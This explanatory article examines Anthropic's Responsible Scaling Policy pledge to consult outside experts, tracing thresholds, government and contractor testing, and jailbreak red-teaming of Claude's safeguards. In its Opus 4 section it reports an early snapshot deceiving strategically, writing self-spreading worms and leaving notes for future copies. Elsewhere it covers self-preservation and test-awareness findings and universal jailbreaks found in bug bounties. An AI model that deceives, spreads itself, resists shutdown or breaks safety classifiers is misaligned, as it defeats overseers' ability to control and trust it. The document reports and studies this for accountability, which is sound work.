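# Anthropic's 2024 pledge to seek outside expert input on its safety determinations

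## What the October 2024 policy promised about outside experts

Anthropic, the American artificial intelligence company that develops the Claude models, has a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks from them, called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) used "catastrophic" only for large-scale harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Version 2.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), took effect on 15 October 2024. It contained the company's first general promise to seek input from outside experts when judging how dangerous a model is and whether the protections around it are sufficient. Anthropic revised the policy on 31 March and 14 May 2025, and replaced it with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026.

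Anthropic wrote the policy and also interprets it. Where the wording is unintentionally ambiguous, a footnote gives the final decision on its meaning to the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), the employee in charge of carrying out the policy.

### Thresholds, safeguards and determinations

A Capability Threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a model needs stronger protections, called Required Safeguards. Version 2.0 had two thresholds. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It reaches the second if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically accelerate the development of AI.

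Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Level (ASL) Standards, named on the model of laboratory biosafety levels. In October 2024 all its models operated under the ASL-2 Standard, a baseline that includes training models to refuse harmful requests and security good enough to stop most opportunistic attackers. Under the stricter ASL-3 Standard, deployment protections must withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and security protections must stop most attackers, including criminal groups and terrorist organisations, from stealing the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model). A model that reaches the CBRN threshold needs both sets of ASL-3 protections, and one that reaches the AI research threshold needs at least the security protections. Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in May 2025.

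A determination is the company's formal judgment of either a model's abilities or the adequacy of its safeguards. Anthropic begins assessing abilities when a model is "notably more capable" than the last one that it fully tested. It defined this as either a fourfold rise in effective compute, a measure that combines raw computing power with better algorithms, or six months of accumulated improvements made after the main training run. Staff then map how someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe, test it, try to draw out its full abilities, and forecast how much better it might soon do. They write up the results in a Capability Report, where they have to make an affirmative case that the model is far enough below the thresholds.

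The report goes to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who together make what the policy calls the "ultimate determination". Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took over as RSO when version 2.0 came out. If the two decide to release the model, they must first share their decision and the report with the Board of Directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside Anthropic's management that the company also consults on changes to the policy. The procedure does not require either body to approve the release.

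If the report doesn't show that the model is below the threshold, Anthropic must act as though the model had crossed it. Anthropic must then put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and write a Safeguards Report, which goes through the same process to the same two people. On paper, doubt therefore counts against release. But the two people who weigh the doubt are executives of a company that earns money by releasing models, so it matters a good deal when in the process outsiders give their input.

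### The wording of the pledge

The pledge consists of two sentences in section 7.2.2 of the policy. Anthropic first committed that it "will solicit input from external experts in relevant domains" while developing and conducting its assessments. It then wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input prior to making final decisions". Only the first sentence creates a duty, since the second just permits what Anthropic was already free to do.

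Sections 3.3 and 4.3, which set out the two decision procedures, go somewhat further. In them, Anthropic wrote that it will "in general" seek internal and external feedback on each type of report and on the executives' conclusions. The stated purpose is to improve future methods, which feedback can do even if it arrives after the decision. For "high-stakes issues", which Anthropic did not define, the chief executive and RSO "will likely" ask for feedback before deciding. Both sections cite 7.2.2 as the basis for this, but 7.2.2 covers advice during the assessment, not feedback on a finished report.

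Section 3.2 covers outside test results separately. Findings from partner organisations and external evaluations "should also be incorporated into the final assessment, when available". Anthropic did not commit in that section to ensuring that such findings would be available, for instance by giving testers early access to every model.

| Stage | Operative wording | What would count as a breach |
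|---|---|---|
| Designing and running assessments (7.2.2) | "will solicit" | Consulting no outside expert |
| Weighing outside test results (3.2) | "should", "when available" | Ignoring results that Anthropic already had |
| Feedback on reports and conclusions (3.3, 4.3) | "in general", "will solicit" | Never asking; a single omission would probably not count |
| Before a high-stakes decision (3.3, 4.3) | "will likely solicit" | Nothing clear, since this is a forecast |
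| Before any other final decision (7.2.2) | "may also solicit" | Nothing |
| Notice to the Board and the Trust before release (3.3, 4.3) | "will share" | Releasing the model without passing on feedback already received |

The wording weakens as the decision approaches and becomes firm again once the decision is made and the papers go to the Board. The pattern is slightly different for security. For the ASL-3 Security Standard, Anthropic had to develop plans for auditing its security programme, but it wrote only that it expected these to include independent validation of its risk assessments and independent testing by renowned expert attackers.

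Anthropic did not define an external expert beyond the words "in relevant domains", so a paid contractor would qualify as readily as an academic with no tie to the company. It set no minimum for the number of experts, the time they get or the material they see. It did not promise to publish their advice or to answer them if they disagree. The policy is more definite about internal feedback, which section 7.1.4 requires Anthropic to seek from staff on every Capability Report and Safeguards Report. One stated aim of that feedback is to find weaknesses and inform the decision "in some circumstances", and the policy has no equivalent sentence about outside experts.

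Such loose wording is common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies, found that discretionary language limits what regulators can verify. It concluded that such frameworks may work better for a company's own risk management than for holding it accountable to outsiders. Anthropic stood out on one measure, scoring 75% for having a dedicated executive risk officer, while the median company scored zero.

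### A disputed report

Suppose Anthropic has tested a new model and drafted a Capability Report arguing that the model falls well short of the CBRN threshold. A university biologist who helped design the tests reads the draft and disagrees. She thinks the testers gave the model too little help with the laboratory questions, and that a patient science graduate could get much further with it than the scores suggest.

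Anthropic has already met its duty under section 7.2.2 by consulting the outside expert on the design of the tests. Showing her the draft was its own choice, or at most its general practice. Her objection does not oblige anyone to rerun the tests, amend the report or reply to her. It can still change the outcome, because the report has to make an affirmative case. If she persuades Amodei and Kaplan that the case fails, they must treat the model as having crossed the threshold and bring in the ASL-3 safeguards. Otherwise, they may approve the release over her objection.

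Before the release goes ahead, they must give the Board and the Trust the decision, the report and "any external feedback", which includes her criticism. Withholding it would be a breach that a later reviewer could establish from the documents. Once the directors and trustees have the feedback, they would know about the dispute. The procedure does not require them to vote, hear from the biologist or delay the release, though it does not stop them from asking questions.

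The biologist has little protection. Anthropic promised its staff an anonymous channel for reporting possible breaches of the policy. It also promised employees, candidates and former employees that it would not use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns publicly. Neither promise covers outside experts, so what she may disclose depends on whatever agreement she signed. The public summary of the report need not mention her. If Anthropic had sent her the report only after the release, her comments would have been treated as input for the next round of tests.

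### The companion promises

In Section 7.2, Anthropic also promised to publish key information about the testing and release of its models, leaving out sensitive details. This included summaries of the Capability and Safeguards Reports whenever it deployed a model, plans for future assessments, and periodic information about internal reports of possible non-compliance. It expected to post updates at least every 6 to 12 months. If it kept a model for internal use or a limited release, it expected to share the details with a US government body rather than the public.

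Anthropic also promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needs stronger protection than the ASL-2 Standard. It did not commit to asking for the government's opinion or waiting for a reply. Government institutes did test Anthropic's models, but under separate arrangements.

The third promise is the only one under which an outsider examines the company's own conduct. About once a year, Anthropic would commission a third party to review whether it had followed the policy's main procedural commitments. The review would cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could check whether a Capability Report existed, whether it reached the Board before the release and whether anyone had asked an outside expert for input, but not whether the model really was below the threshold. Anthropic noted that nobody had yet done such a review for a policy of this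 kind and that it expected to adjust the list of commitments over time. It did not promise to publish the findings. The looser verbs in the table also limit the review, since a reviewer cannot fault Anthropic for skipping a step that it only "may" take.

### What changed between versions

Version 1.0 often mentioned experts but included no general promise to consult them on determinations. Anthropic described working with biosecurity specialists on its bioweapons tests, and it developed its tests of autonomous behaviour with ARC Evals, the non-profit evaluation group now called METR. For ASL-3, the deployed system had to withstand attacks by world-class experts, probably for many dozens of hours per topic, without giving them seriously dangerous help. These experts did not have to come from outside the company. External audits appeared only in a tentative sketch of ASL-4, a level Anthropic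 had not yet defined.

Version 2.0 added the general pledge to seek outside expert input and the annual procedural review. It still required "red-teaming", or probing a system as an adversary would, but no longer set a number of hours or called for world-class experts. Anthropic explained in a footnote that it chose not to specify the exact protocol because a sensible pass mark depends on factors such as how well it monitors use and how fast it can respond to a breach.

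The two 2025 revisions kept the October 2024 sentences on expert input, outside test results and the annual review unchanged. In version 2.1, Anthropic added a second CBRN threshold, for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, and split the AI research threshold in two. It also corrected an error in section 4.3, where the 2024 text said that executives would send the Board a Capability Report, rather than a Safeguards Report, after a decision about safeguards. Version 2.2, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard by excluding sophisticated insiders from the attackers it must stop. Version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was the first to include rules for choosing external reviewers.

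### First reactions

SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 after the update. Its main complaint was that Anthropic had replaced precise thresholds and safeguards with qualitative descriptions, so outsiders had to trust the company's handling of them. The score can't be compared with later ones because by July 2025 SaferAI was using 65 criteria and a percentage scale, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). The complaint is partly fair. Version 1.0 had a numerical trigger for autonomy, a 50% success rate on a set of tasks, but Anthropic had described the five tasks it listed as examples and placeholders.

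Vaguer thresholds leave more to the judgment of whoever applies them. Zach Stein-Perlman, who compares AI companies' safety commitments, started from this point in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024). He accepted that the exact safeguards are hard to specify in advance, but argued that this made the checks on the procedure very important, and he found little more than a decision by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO). He thought a more ambitious policy would have had strong third-party auditing, and that the phrase "when available" was a missed opportunity to commit to outside testing. In the discussion below the post, he became more favorable to flexible security commitments, but said strong versions of them need external audits.

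A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to a repost of the company's announcement, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, objected that safety measures now depended on the personal judgment of Amodei and Kaplan, and that a chief executive has a huge incentive to release models. Another reader replied that the executives only rule on a report in which staff have already argued that the model is safe, so in practice they gain a veto. The first commenter withdrew that part of the criticism but maintained that the triggers had become more subjective. The reply describes the procedure fairly, but the worry about incentives remains, because the staff who write the report work for the same company and nobody has to hear from an outside expert before the decision.

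Anthropic argued in the changelog for more flexibility because tests fixed in advance can miss new risks or prove too strict, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for the Board to approve each one beforehand. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) drew on a first internal review of the company's compliance. The review found that Anthropic had finished one set of evaluations three days late, had been unclear about where to record changes to its placeholder tests, and had run some evaluations without standard techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. Anthropic judged the added risk minimal and concluded that it needed both more flexible rules and better tracking of compliance. None of the lapses involved outside experts. Anthropic's reasons support loosening test schedules and methods, but they do not explain why advice before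 a final decision should be optional.

An Anthropic employee told Stein-Perlman that they knew of no third party able to perform such an audit. The employee pointed to the new pledge on expert feedback and to Anthropic's funding of new evaluators, and called third-party auditing a "fabricated option" for the time being. Stein-Perlman replied that METR had earlier worked under a non-disclosure agreement and without enough access for a proper evaluation, and that Anthropic could offer access before release and let METR publish. A METR staff member then wrote that METR could not promise thorough evaluations for every leading company at short notice, but that the companies' willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity. The staff member added that some useful work needed little of METR's time, such as going through a checklist of good evaluation practice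 or placing an observer inside the company. That answer weakens the employee's case for waiting, because Anthropic could have written these less demanding forms of outside scrutiny into version 2.0 even if nobody was yet ready to carry out a full audit.

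## Outside testing of model capabilities before release

Outsiders help Anthropic judge a new model's abilities in two ways. Some are contractors who write tests, take part in them or grade the answers, while Anthropic decides what the scores mean for a Capability Threshold. Others run their own tests and reach their own findings. The most prominent are two government bodies, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) and the UK AI Safety Institute (UK AISI), which test Claude models under voluntary agreements with Anthropic. In 2025 the US government renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the British government renamed its own the AI Security Institute.

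Government testing would probably have happened without the pledge, since the US agreement came before it and outlasted the policy. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the US institute, announced the agreement on 29 August 2024, nearly seven weeks before version 2.0 took effect. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* explains that the institute was to get access to major new models before and after their release, and planned to give Anthropic feedback on possible safety improvements. OpenAI signed a similar agreement. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the partnerships with both companies were still running under renegotiated terms in May 2026, ten weeks after version 3.0 took effect.

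### How findings reach the decision

Testers usually get a version of the model saved during training, for a limited period before release. They send their findings to Anthropic, where the Frontier Red Team tests for dangerous abilities and writes the Capability Report. A second internal group, the Alignment Stress Testing team, writes a critique of the report. The report and critique then go to Amodei and Kaplan. Outside findings mostly reach the two executives through staff who have weighed them against the company's own results.

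Contractors do much of the biological testing. The consultancy Deloitte supplies biosecurity specialists who question the model and grade other people's attempts to use it. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, writes virology tests, and the company Sepal AI has provided trial participants. Paid testers can still write their own conclusions, as Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, has done under contract with Anthropic.

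Anthropic does not test its models for nuclear and radiological weapons risks itself. Since February 2024 it has relied almost entirely on the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy. To protect secret nuclear information, the NNSA gives the company only high-level metrics and guidance, so the executives cannot inspect the details of the assessment they rely on for this part of the CBRN threshold.

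### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

The fullest public account of outside testing concerns the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024, a week after version 2.0 took effect. The two institutes tested the model and shared their initial findings with Anthropic before release. They published a summary and a technical report four weeks after the launch.

Their tests covered biology, cyber attacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. They compared the model with the previous version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. Staff first tried out their tests on a practice set of tasks, fixed problems that might be limiting the model's performance, and then ran the full set. In many tests the model worked as an agent, meaning it could use software tools and take a series of steps towards a goal.

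NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* gives these scores:

| Tester and task | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| US AISI: 40 public cybersecurity challenges | 32.5% | 35% |
| UK AISI: cybersecurity tasks at "apprentice" level | 36% | 29% |
| US AISI: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% |
| UK AISI: software engineering | 66% | 64% |
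| UK AISI: general reasoning | 47% | 35% |

Some of these gaps are very small. On the US cyber test, the scores of 32.5% and 35% differ by only one challenge, 13 versus 14. The institutes also tuned their agents mainly for the two Claude models, which made the institutes less likely to underestimate the new model but could bias comparisons in Claude's favour.

US AISI tested biology with a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Without tools, the model scored well below human experts in every category except reading tables. With bioinformatics software, it beat both the experts and the comparison models on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Any quick test can therefore mislead, because the same model can score above or below experts depending on the tools testers give it. UK AISI also tested biology but did not publish the results or explain why.

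None of these scores shows whether the model had crossed a Capability Threshold. The CBRN threshold concerns help with weapons, whereas the US biology questions concern ordinary research skills, and the institutes did not try to connect the two. In the technical report, US AISI and UK AISI called their findings preliminary and warned readers not to treat them as a sign that the model was safe or suitable for release. They expected users to find ways to get better performance from the model than the institutes had in the time available. They also spent far less on each task than a human worker would have cost, so the scores may understate what the model could do with a bigger budget. Anthropic had to decide for itself what the findings meant for the threshold.

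### The Claude 3.7 Sonnet decision

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes the role of outside advice in a full determination made in February 2025. Staff tested six snapshots and put the highest score from any of them in the Capability Report. The results were hard to interpret, so the Frontier Red Team and the Alignment Stress Testing team debated them over several rounds. Anthropic then consulted external experts on the final evaluation results, the red team finished its report, and the two executives decided that the ASL-2 Standard was still enough.

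The biological evidence shows why a second opinion might have been useful. In one trial, participants had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for obtaining a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans:

- Participants from Sepal averaged 24% without Claude and 50% with it.
- Anthropic employees averaged 27% without Claude and 57% with it.
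- One employee with Claude scored 91%.

In both groups, the model multiplied the average score by about 2.1. In its threat analysis, Anthropic put the acceptable limit at 2.8 and significant extra risk at 5. Every plan still contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

Other results were less reassuring. Claude scored 69.7% on a long virology task that SecureBio and Deloitte helped to develop. Anthropic considered a score below 50% enough to rule out ASL-3 abilities and a score above 80% a sign of them, so the result was inconclusive. Deloitte's specialists questioned the model for three days and concluded that it did not need ASL-3 protections. Some experts thought that it made too many critical errors to guide anyone through the whole process, while others pointed to notable improvements in parts of it. Anthropic saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3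 safeguards.

In this case Anthropic did more than the pledge required, since asking for advice before a final decision was optional. But it didn't name the experts it consulted on the final results, give their number or fields, or report what they thought. Nor did it say whether any of them disagreed or whether their comments changed the report. Outsiders can learn from the system card only that Anthropic says it consulted experts.

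The two institutes tested the model before release, and Anthropic "drew on this analysis" in making its determination. It also sent its Capability Report to both institutes and to METR for feedback. It is unclear whether these three were the unnamed experts, or whether their feedback arrived before the decision.

Contractors can also influence a determination through seemingly technical choices. Deloitte later updated its grading scheme for the weapons-planning trial, and under the new scheme Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved scores by a factor of 1.53 instead of about 2.1. Both figures are below Anthropic's limit, so the change would not have altered this decision. For a model nearer the limit, a revision of that size could affect the decision as much as an expert's opinion.

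### Claude Opus 4 and Apollo's warning

In its next determination, in May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter ASL-3 Standard because it could not rule out that the model needed it. It released the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the two models shows that Opus 4 improved scores in the planning trial by a factor of 2.53, close to but below the limit of 2.8. On one of two virology tasks, the model scored 0.83, just above the level that Anthropic treated as a sign of ASL-3 ability. Deloitte's specialists saw substantially more risk in some stages of obtaining a weapon, and several outside partners found the model different in kind from any they had tested before. These reports supported stricter safeguards, and Anthropic mentioned them in explaining its conclusions. This is the best public evidence that outside opinion influenced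 a determination, although the virology scores might have led to the same result without it.

The two institutes tested Opus 4 for CBRN, cyber and autonomy risks. Anthropic did not publish their findings or describe any particular effect they had on the decision, though it listed third-party assessments among its evidence. It wrote that the institutes "will also receive" a lightly redacted copy of the Capability Report, which suggests they had not read it when the card came out. Anthropic repeated word for word the sentence about consulting external experts on the final results, and again did not identify them.

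Anthropic was much more open about Apollo Research's testing. Apollo tested an early snapshot of Opus 4 for sabotage and deception, and found that the snapshot engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. It tried to write self-spreading computer worms and left hidden notes for future copies of itself, though Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy the snapshot publicly or inside the company.

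Anthropic published this advice and broadly accepted the findings, which matched its own observations. It attributed them largely to the snapshot's readiness to obey harmful instructions from developers, a fault it had not yet corrected. It also noted that most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost" and that some scenarios looked artificial. Anthropic then released a later version with the fault mostly fixed. As far as the card shows, nobody ran Apollo's tests on the final model, and Anthropic relied on its own similar tests to conclude that the problem was gone.

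Apollo's warning was about how a model tends to behave, while the thresholds in force at the time covered what a model is able to do, so the formal determination did not depend on the advice. The episode also shows that early testing gives a company time to fix a fault, but outsiders cannot know whether the fix worked unless the tester gets access to the fixed version too.

### When Anthropic decides that less testing is enough

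Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did not go through a comprehensive assessment because, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model, it did not meet the policy's definition of "notably more capable". Anthropic used automated tests and left out the planning trials and questioning by outside experts. It applied ASL-3 safeguards anyway, because the new model beat Claude Opus 4.1 on many tests and Opus 4.1 already had them. Further expert advice on ASL-3 would therefore have made little difference. The case for skipping that advice is weaker for the higher CBRN threshold, which covers help to state weapons programmes, because Anthropic concluded that the model did not reach it mainly from automated tests, some of which outside firms had helped to build.

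UK AISI and Apollo tested the model's behaviour, and Anthropic published summaries of their findings. UK AISI got access on 22 September and the model came out that month, so it had at most eight days to test before release. Anthropic acknowledged the "fairly short notice". In UK AISI's scenarios, the model acted to preserve itself about half as often as Claude Sonnet 4, but it remarked that it was in a test 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for the older model. Apollo found no strategic deception on tasks where comparison models deceived up to 12% of the time. However, the model remarked unambiguously that it was being tested in 58% of cases, and Apollo could not rule out that it was behaving well partly because it had noticed the test.

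Models' ability to recognise evaluations limits what a brief outside test can establish. In *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards, quoted Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.6 could often recognise an evaluation without mentioning it. He predicted that later models would get better at telling tests from real use while commenting on it less. If he is right, outside testers will need deeper access to a model, because they will be less able to judge from its written output whether it has recognised the test.

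Anthropic continued to involve government testers for its most capable models, working with CAISI on biological tests of Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 aimed at the higher CBRN threshold. Anthropic presented this work among its own biological evaluations, so it is harder to tell whether CAISI acted as a contractor or an independent tester for these two models.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 came out on 17 February 2026, a week before version 3.0 replaced the policy. This time no government body tested the model before release. Anthropic explained in its *System Card* (2026) that Sonnet 4.6 was "not a frontier model", because its abilities were generally below those of Opus 4.6. Reserving testers' time for more capable models is sensible if the ranking is right, but Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on a set of hard software engineering problems. It solved an average of 21.7 out of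 45, below the threshold of 22.5. Anthropic also said it was in a "gray zone" over whether the model could automate an entry-level researcher's job. It had already put the safeguards for that capability threshold in place, which reduced the harm a wrong answer could do.

Leaving out the government tests did not breach the pledge, because it covered outside results only "when available". Stein-Perlman had criticised this gap. Anthropic's own classification of a model determined whether it received a full assessment or a government test.

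The table compares five releases. It leaves out contractors who only built, staffed or graded Anthropic's own tests.

| Release | Outside testers | What they tested | Findings made public | Stated effect on the determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | US AISI, UK AISI | Biology, cyber, software and AI development, safeguards | Yes, except UK biology results | None in the institutes' report |
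| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | US AISI, UK AISI | All domains in the policy | None in the system card | Informed the determination; no details |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, May 2025 | US AISI and UK AISI; Apollo (Opus 4 only in each case) | CBRN, cyber and autonomy; sabotage and deception | Apollo's summary only | Listed as evidence; no particular effect |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo | Behaviour, including deception and self-preservation | Summaries from both | None |
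| Claude Sonnet 4.6, February 2026 | No government tester | No government tests | Not applicable | Not applicable |

### Reasons for secrecy

Anthropic says it withholds some CBRN thresholds and results because they are sensitive. A detailed list of the steps at which a model fails could help someone work around those failures. The company wrote in the system cards for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 that it shared its complete assessment with its outside red-teamers and pre-release testing partners. Those outsiders were much better placed than the public to spot a weak argument.

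Anthropic could have published how many experts it consulted, their fields and whether any of them objected without revealing anything about weapons, so the need to protect weapons information does not explain why it omitted these details. Embarrassment alone does not seem to explain the omissions either, since Anthropic published Apollo's advice against deployment. Behavioural findings are easier to publish because they contain few technical secrets, but they also had the least bearing on the policy's thresholds.

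Anthropic became less specific about who tested its models for chemical weapons risks. It runs no such tests of its own under the policy. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, it named the two government institutes as the source of the chemical risk analysis that informed its views. For Sonnet 4.5, it wrote only that it relied on "a number of partners".

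## Outside input on whether the safeguards were adequate

Anthropic also promised to consult outside experts when judging whether its safeguards were adequate. It first had to make that judgment under the ASL-3 Standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4.

### What Anthropic had to show

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), then in force, required staff to make an affirmative case in the Safeguards Report, as in a Capability Report. If they couldn't, Anthropic had to restrict the model's deployment and further scaling.

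For deployment, the policy sets seven criteria for resistance to persistent misuse, including several layers of defence, quick repair of any breach, continued monitoring and equivalent protection when the model runs on a partner's systems. Red-teaming must show that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to consistently get seriously dangerous help. Under these rules, Anthropic's own staff could do all the testing.

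The security protections must stop attackers including corporate spies and states that hack without a particular target, but they need not stop state programmes that single out Anthropic. Under the policy, Anthropic is expected to arrange independent validation and testing of these protections, along with an audit of a sample of the controls to see whether they work. The expectation of outside scrutiny is therefore clearer for security, about which Anthropic can publish less.

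### Activating ASL-3 as a precaution

After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model, Opus 4, the stricter ASL-3 protections before it knew whether the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted the protections ready before a model required them and expected to improve them by using them. When it launched Opus 4, Anthropic was still studying whether the model had crossed the threshold for ASL-3, and it reserved the option of returning to ASL-2.

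The main new protection was a set of Constitutional Classifiers, separate language models that read users' messages and Claude's answers and block a narrow range of harmful content. At first they covered only biological weapons. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, techniques that reliably get past a model's protections on many questions. Anthropic focused on these because it expected that an amateur would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a weapon.

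Deloitte, SecureBio and participants in a workshop run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped to form that view by advising Anthropic on how an attacker might use a model. The company called such consultations "key" to meeting the policy's requirement to map the threats. It did not publish the detailed threat models, so other specialists cannot check whether it drew the right conclusions from the advice.

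Anthropic also had to decide what "robust" meant, and in the public version of its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), it took the word to require "significant obstacles" on the most likely paths to harm. It acknowledged that others might read the standard more strictly, but thought a stricter reading would impose burdens out of proportion to the benefits. It expected that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Someone who thought that was too often could accept every test result in the report and still conclude that the safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic did not report asking any outside expert whether its reading was reasonable.

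### What red-teamers found

In the largest tests, members of the public tried to get past an earlier set of classifiers, which Anthropic had trained to block questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who succeeded on the first question, only four succeeded on all eight. Each of the four took at least an estimated 33 hours, and they averaged 50. In an earlier study, 405 invited red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak that drew out nearly as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

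These results are good evidence that the method works, but they do not show how well the version protecting Opus 4 worked. The deployed classifiers were smaller, and Anthropic had tuned them to block fewer harmless requests. To partly fill this gap in the evidence, the company replayed successful attacks from an outside bug bounty, which paid people for reporting weaknesses. The new classifiers stopped 98.3% of these attacks, compared with 93.1% for the earlier system. However, replaying old attacks is an easier test than facing people who can adapt to the new defences.

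Before launch, Anthropic ran a bug bounty with the security company HackerOne on the newer classifiers, which were then protecting Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. This and other red-teaming found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic said it had effective fixes for all of them.

It also tested how much one jailbreak helped. Twenty-four people with scientific training but no biology experience tried to plan how to obtain a dangerous virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unprotected model, and eight had a protected model and an expert's jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, even though it got an extra day because of technical problems. Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would be as weak. With eight people in each group, the trial could also easily have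 missed a modest effect.

At least one outside result was less favourable. *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment*, a commentary on the Claude 4 launch, reports that the research organisation FAR AI found a simple universal jailbreak in a six-hour test. That is far less than the 33-hour minimum in the public challenge, although the two tests may have used different questions and standards of success.

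### What the government institutes did

Neither of Anthropic's May 2025 reports names a government tester. Four months later, Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) disclosed that both institutes had tested several versions of the classifiers, on models including Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, before release. This testing went well beyond the safeguards portion of the institutes' joint test in November 2024.

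Anthropic gave the institutes prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. The institutes could see the classifiers' scores as they worked. Anthropic also gave them Safeguards Reports and details of how the system was built, its known weaknesses, and the rules on what it should block. The teams were in touch daily at critical stages. Ordinary bug-bounty participants have much less access and information, so the institutes' failure to break a defence would be more reassuring than theirs.

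Outside testers broke several of the safeguards. Anthropic says it patched some of the weaknesses they found and improved its detection of disguised requests. After one universal jailbreak, it restructured the safeguards to address the whole class of weakness rather than the single case. In September 2025 it was still using a more recent finding to improve the system. These are the most specific changes Anthropic has attributed to outside input on its safeguards.

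The institutes also advised Anthropic on what evidence to require, how to monitor deployed models and how fast it could respond to a breach, and they helped it find places where its threat models might need more support. Anthropic did not say what support was missing, or whether this advice reached Amodei and Kaplan before they approved the safeguards for Opus 4. This account is Anthropic's own, and it describes the weaknesses the company addressed but does not give the institutes' assessment of any that remained.

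In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz inferred from Anthropic's August 2026 figures that UK AISI, a government body, was much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other channels. He doubted that even UK AISI had come close to finding everything an attacker could. If he is right, a bug bounty that turns up few jailbreaks is weak evidence that the safeguards are sound.

Anthropic does not report that any of these outsiders judged the safeguards adequate. Red-teamers tried to break the classifiers, biosecurity specialists advised on threats, and the institutes did testing and some review. Anthropic alone combined this input and concluded that the safeguards met the ASL-3 Deployment Standard.

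### Security, where outsiders can say less

Outsiders also examined the protections around the model's weights. Anthropic hired third parties to audit its initial design for the ASL-3 controls, and they made "important suggestions" for improving it. Outside partners checked that the company's list of threats was complete, and penetration testers simulated attacks. Anthropic also held several general security certifications, some of which required audits. These show that it follows recognised practices, but the auditors who grant them do not assess whether it meets its own ASL-3 Standard.

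The public evidence is thinner than for deployment:

| | Deployment safeguards | Security safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders involved | Red-teamers, bug-bounty participants, biosecurity specialists, CAISI, UK AISI | Auditors, penetration testers, consultants, none named |
| Figures published | Numbers of testers, hours, block rates, rewards | More than 100 new controls; 5.2% of staff in security work |
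| Problems published | A few jailbreaks and general types of weakness | That auditors made suggestions, but not what they were |
| Outside verdict on the ASL-3 Standard | None reported | None reported |

The difference is partly unavoidable. Anthropic can repair a classifier and then describe the old weakness in general terms, while a list of gaps in its network could help a thief until they were all closed. But Anthropic could, at little risk, publish the names of its auditors, the dates of their work and whether they examined the finished controls or only the design. Anthropic said it kept much of the security account brief to save space and because professionals already know the methods.

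### The narrowed rule on insiders

Anthropic changed the security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised" insiders from the threats it had to protect against. Version 2.2 excludes all sophisticated insiders, the employees best placed to steal a model. Anthropic defines them as people who have lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access.

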